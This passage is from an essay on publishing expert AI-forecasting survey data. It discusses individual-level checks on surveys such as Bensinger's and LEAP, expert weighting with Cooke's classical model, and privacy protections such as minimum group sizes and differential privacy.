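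## What outsiders cannot check, and what more could be released

A reader who doubts a published median can examine the wording of the question and the rule for choosing respondents, if the organiser publishes both. Most other checks require the individual answers. The organiser can run those checks privately, but outsiders then have to trust both her choice of checks and her arithmetic.

### A spreadsheet with 44 rows

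In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI, surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people who deployed them intended. The 44 people who answered gave a median of 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behaviour. The means were about 30% and 40%.

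Bensinger also released an anonymised spreadsheet with one row per respondent. Each row contains the respondent's answers to both questions, any comments, their type of work and, if they chose to give it, their employer.

With this file, anyone can combine the answers differently. For too little research, the geometric mean of odds is 25%, halfway between the median and the mean. Readers can also test whether Bensinger's own colleagues drove the results. Without the five people who named MIRI as their employer, the mean for unintended behaviour falls from 40% to 35%, but the median stays at 30%. (Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also work at MIRI.)

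The rows also show how each person's two answers compare. The two medians are 10 points apart, but the median gap between a respondent's own answers is 5 points. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 14 thought unintended behaviour was no more likely to ruin the future than too little research.

Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about research. Of the 19 respondents he used to test this, 11 (58%) did. Another five answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "10% or more", he would have been right, with 16 of the 19 (84%) meeting that threshold. Readers can't tell from the published median of 20% that the result depended on how answers of exactly 10% were counted.

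Three respondents commented that, under another reading of the question about unintended behaviour, they would have answered 15% instead of 50%, 38% instead of 56%, and 85% instead of 96%. Substituting these numbers lowers the mean by 1.5 points and leaves the median unchanged, so these misunderstandings barely affect the result.

Individual data also helps outsiders find plain mistakes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed predictions about AI and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Someone with only their conclusion would have had little chance of finding the mistake. Adamczewski also needed the individual answers to test other ways of combining ESPAI's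 forecasts.

### Changed minds or changed members

Suppose 55 members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 45 put it at 30%. The median is 5%. Before the next wave, 12 of the members who answered 5% leave, and everyone else gives the same answer as before. With 43 answers of 5% and 45 of 30%, the median is now 30%. A journalist could truthfully report that the panel's median estimate had risen sixfold, even though no member had changed their estimate.

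The mean rises only from 16.3% to 17.8%. This might make a careful reader suspicious, but she still couldn't tell what had happened, because slightly higher estimates from a few members could have raised the mean by the same amount.

To find out, someone has to link each member's answers across waves. An organiser can do this privately and publish the medians for only the members who answered both times. In this example that median is 30% in both waves, so the change came from the departures. Because ESPAI makes a new list of recently published researchers for each round, a change in who answered could explain part of the rise in its median probability of extinction from 5% to 10%.

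### How forecasts of 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a typical expert panel. The research organisation Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table covers the forecasters who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the outcome.

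| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
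| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

Without the individual answers, readers could have compared the medians with the outcomes, but they couldn't have calculated the last column. Across all seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, so the forecasters who gave ranges were only slightly overconfident on average, though they were much too confident about revenue.

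Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. Anyone can compare a published median with a corrected outcome, but only someone with the respondents' individual ranges can recount how many contained it.

Without the date of each forecast, readers also cannot discover that the nearly perfect median for FrontierMath partly reflects errors cancelling out. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high.

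The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge much about anyone's skill.

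People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the five benchmarks as people who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from around −6 to 2, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Outsiders could not have made this comparison from a survey that published only medians.

Some forecasters' names are public. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Cotra registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, according to her post on Planned Obsolescence. The AI Futures Project team that published *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also registered its 2025 forecasts in advance and later compared them with the results. Someone would come third even if everyone guessed, so one good year is weak evidence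 of skill. It is stronger evidence for people who already had a good record, such as Wildeford.

Longer records exist for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of its questions, on which superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

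LEAP's early forecasts seem to have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts expected too little progress, and that superforecasters and the public expected even less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd, a LEAP panellist, published several of his own forecasts. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems on track. By his count, three of his forecasts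 fell within his own ranges, and the two that missed were too low.

He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. AI may have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the proof.

Todd deserves credit for including embarrassing misses. But panellists can wait until the outcome is known before deciding whether to reveal their forecasts, and those with poor records have good reason to stay silent. The Forecasting Research Institute can avoid this problem without naming anyone by scoring the whole panel and publishing the distribution of scores.

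### Giving accurate experts more weight

Organisers who know each expert's record can give more weight to those who have been accurate. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

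The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit those percentages. If pᵢ is the expected share for interval i, sᵢ the actual share and N the number of questions, the organiser calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

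If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to twenty questions should fall into her four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of 0.62. One whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a score of 0.006, because the truth fell outside her 90% range eight times instead of the expected two.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher the more concentrated her probability is relative to a flat distribution over all plausible values. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The expert with a calibration score of 0.006 would need about a hundred times the other expert's information score to get the same weight, and information scores rarely differ by nearly that much.

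Outsiders can't weight experts by their accuracy on test questions from medians alone, because they need each expert's answers to those questions and to the question of interest. The organiser can calculate the weights privately and publish the weighted result beside the unweighted one, along with the test questions and the cutoff. If the two results differ a lot, readers learn that the experts who were most accurate on the test questions disagree with the rest.

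For AI, LEAP's short-term forecasts could serve as test questions. But weighting extinction estimates by the results would assume that people who accurately predict next year's benchmark scores also judge long-term risk well. Experts and superforecasters performed equally overall on the tournament's 38 questions, so their results give no clear reason to prefer either group's estimate of that risk.

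### An error outsiders found without individual answers

The dispute over LEAP's scenario question shows how much readers can check with only the questionnaire and the report. The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported a forecast vote share as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* identified the mistake by comparing the report's summary with the question, which the Institute had printed in full and which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The post had appeared by 20 November 2025, and by 2 December the Institute had changed the report's wording.

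A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability q, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't. On average she expects a vote share of

qa + (1 − q)b

If she thinks the panel would judge almost perfectly, with a = 90% and b = 5%, then a forecast vote share of 23% means she gives rapid progress a 21% chance. If she expects a more confused panel, with a = 70% and b = 20%, the same forecast means she gives it only a 6% chance. The survey didn't ask for a or b, so outsiders couldn't calculate q even from the individual forecasts.

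A LEAP report author explained that the question asks about the panel's later verdict so that the Institute can reward accurate forecasts, even though people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI progressed. He immediately agreed that the report should have said "best matching", because panellists had to choose the closest of three scenarios rather than one that fitted exactly.

The author did not accept the critic's other main objection, that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey has no option for stalled progress, which might lead respondents to treat fairly rapid progress as the minimum. The author replied that respondents could choose "slow" for anything slower, and that some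 people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

Releasing individual answers wouldn't settle this disagreement, since everyone saw the same three scenarios. The Institute would have to give a random part of the panel a version with a slower scenario and compare the forecasts. Respondents' written reasons could help show how many of them read the vote share as a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said publicly that he did so.

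### Do anonymous experts deserve any credence?

A commenter on the Summit survey wrote that they put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts". Readers have to take the organiser's word that unnamed respondents are experts. Publishing names would let readers check whether respondents are qualified, who pays them and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

How much respondents' names matter depends on what the reader wants to learn. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers believe needs a sound rule for choosing respondents and some assurance that the organiser followed it. ESPAI has a rule that outsiders can apply, so the names of its 1,580 respondents would add little, and few readers would look them up.

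Readers could judge better whether the experts are right from their forecasting records than from their names. A forecaster identified only by a code, but whose last fifty forecasts are public, has given better evidence of her skill than a famous professor who has never had a forecast scored. The professor may still know more about AI, but fame is only indirect evidence of that.

The objection is stronger when an expert's answer depends on evidence that others haven't seen. If one member of a small panel has watched a model do something dangerous, readers will want to know whether she was in a position to see it. The organiser can confirm her role without naming her, though in a small company her colleagues may then know who she is. The objection also applies to some extent to the Summit survey, since outsiders have neither a list of respondents nor an invitation rule they could apply themselves.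 That is a reason to discount its results as evidence about the field, but they still show what 59 attendees thought.

### What a summary already gives away

Withholding rows doesn't always keep answers private. The Summit's published range of 5% to 95% consists of two individual answers, the lowest and the highest. An attendee who has told friends that she puts the risk at 95% probably gave the highest one. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would leave out the most extreme answers, and about six people would be at or beyond each end.

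In a panel of five, the usual summary (the lowest answer, the quartiles, the median and the highest answer) can reveal every answer. If the members answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and the quartiles are calculated by the common rule, the summary consists of exactly those five numbers. The organiser has then unintentionally published all the data except the names.

Averages can also reveal an answer when somebody joins or leaves. If ten answers average 20% and an eleventh brings the average to 25%, the newcomer said

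11 × 25% − 10 × 20% = 75%

Rounding gives some protection. If the organiser rounds both averages to the nearest whole percentage, the newcomer's answer could be from about 65% to 85%. Rounding to the nearest five points widens the range to 22.5% to 100%.

A median usually reveals less, but it can still reveal one person's exact answer. If the middle two of ten answers are 10% and 20%, the median is 15%. If an eleventh person joins and the median becomes 20%, readers learn only that she said 20% or more, but if it becomes 17%, they know she said 17%.

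### Separate lists and minimum group sizes

A survey organiser can publish the answers to each question as a separate list, sorted by size, instead of releasing each respondent's full set of answers. Readers can then calculate any average they like for a question, but can't tell which answers came from the same person. They therefore can't make checks that depend on pairs of answers, such as measuring the gap between each respondent's two answers in Bensinger's data.

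An exact number can still identify someone. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 0.019, and a colleague who had heard that figure before would recognise it. A histogram hides exact answers by giving only the number of answers in each band. But the organiser has to choose the bands carefully, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On Bensinger's question about research, 14% of respondents answered below 10%, and 37% answered 10% or below. The organiser should therefore state whether a band labelled "0% to 10%" includes 10%.

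Many organisers publish subgroup figures only for groups that meet a minimum size, such as five or ten people. Bensinger's respondents who named an employer formed groups of ten, six, five, four and two. With a minimum of five, he could have combined the two smallest into a group of six.

Omitting a small group from the published results may not keep its members' answers private. If readers know the size and average of every other group and of the whole panel, they can work out the missing average by subtraction. In a group of two, each member could then use her own answer to calculate the other's. Answers in a larger group can also be exposed if everyone agrees. If all ten employees of one company give at least a 50% chance of catastrophe, their employer can see from a chart of the group's answers that each of them did.

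Comments are often more likely than numbers to reveal who a respondent is. In Bensinger's spreadsheet, one respondent describes their research topic and another mentions how long ago they stopped working on AI, each beside the name of an employer. Colleagues could probably identify at least one of them. Bensinger could have put the comments and employers in separate files, though readers then couldn't have seen whether respondents with the same employer had similar reasons for their numbers.

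### Codes that last from wave to wave

If each forecaster keeps the same code from one survey to the next, as in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, outsiders can tell whether the results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. They can also score each forecaster over many years. The organiser has to decide what happens to the code when a forecaster changes jobs. It should stay with her if the forecasts are her own, but if they come from a team, it may make more sense for it to stay with the firm.

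The longer an expert keeps the same code, the more chances readers have to match it to a name. Suppose someone knows three forecasts by one of LEAP's 339 experts, and a tenth of the panel gave each of those answers. If the answers are unrelated, the expected number of other experts who match all three is only about 0.34, so the three forecasts will often identify a single row.

This is a practical problem for LEAP, because Todd has already published several of his forecasts. If the Institute released coded rows, readers could look for the one with 32% for FrontierMath in 2026, 97% for FrontierMath in 2030, and 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro. They could then read all his other answers, including any about catastrophic risk that he chose not to publish. Economists in the Philadelphia survey face the same problem if they submit forecasts they have published elsewhere, but few of them would mind if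 strangers learned their views on inflation.

The Institute could reduce the risk by giving each panellist one code for questions about AI capabilities and another for questions about harm. Readers could still see how each panellist's views on either topic changed. They couldn't tell whether panellists who expect rapid progress also expect more harm, so the organiser would have to publish that comparison.

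### Access under conditions

With controlled access, the organiser gives individual responses only to researchers who apply and promise not to identify anyone. They may have to work on a secure computer, and someone checks their tables before publication. Researchers can then run nearly every check in this section, including ones nobody thought of when the survey began.

An easier option is for the organiser to keep the individual answers private and publish a file of invented answers with the same columns. Outsiders use this file to write and test their code, then send the code to the organiser to run on the real answers. The organiser still has to inspect the output before releasing it, because a badly chosen table can reveal one person's answer.

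Both arrangements give the organiser power over her critics. She might refuse access to someone who suspects an error, or take a year to reply. A university archive or another independent body could handle requests instead, and a public list of requests and refusals would make unfair treatment easier to notice.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any published result can depend on one person. The organiser adds random noise to each figure before releasing it. Changing one respondent's answers then changes the probability of any particular published result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, a common choice for illustrations, that factor is about 2.7. Smaller values of ε give more privacy but need more noise.

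One person can move the average of n answers between 0% and 100% by at most 100/n points. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 100/(nε) points. An organiser who publishes several averages from the same people has to divide ε among the averages. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise for panels of various sizes, with a total ε of 1.

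| Panel | One published average | Each of twenty published averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 experts | 14 points | 283 points |
| 59, like the Summit survey | 2.4 points | 48 points |
| 339, like LEAP | 0.4 points | 8 points |
| 1,321, like ESPAI's 2023 extinction question | 0.1 points | 2 points |

With ten experts, the noise would make even one average nearly useless. For the Summit's single question about extinction or disempowerment, the noise would be slightly smaller than the sampling error of about 3 points, so the result would be less precise but still usable. If the Summit had published twenty averages, the noise would have been too large for any of them to be useful.

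Medians need a different method, because one answer can move a median a long way if few answers are near the middle. In the panel with 43 answers of 5% and 45 of 30%, a few people could decide whether the organiser reports 5% or 30%. Enough noise to hide their influence would also hide the median.

The noise added for differential privacy distorts the results of large surveys much less than those of small panels, though people in small panels are usually easier to identify. A small panel may do better with controlled access, where researchers see exact answers but the public doesn't.

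### Letting experts choose

An organiser can also ask respondents whether they want their names published with their answers. This suits people who have already stated their views in public, and it lets readers question them about their reasons. But respondents who agree to be named may differ from the rest, so the organiser should compare their median with the median for all respondents.

Publishing some experts' answers by name can reveal the answers of those who stayed anonymous. If ten experts average 20% and the eight who agreed to be named average 15%, the other two must average 40%. If only one expert is unnamed, readers can calculate her exact answer and, if they have a list of panel members, identify her. The organiser could round the overall average more coarsely or publish names only if several experts remain unnamed.

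An organiser needs to decide what to release before the survey starts, as ESPAI's organisers did, because respondents decide how frankly to answer based on what she promises. If she promised to publish only summary figures, she can't fairly release individual responses later without asking respondents again, and those with the most sensitive answers may be the most likely to refuse. She could still publish more summaries, such as histograms or the median for people who answered both times, if the groups are large enough.
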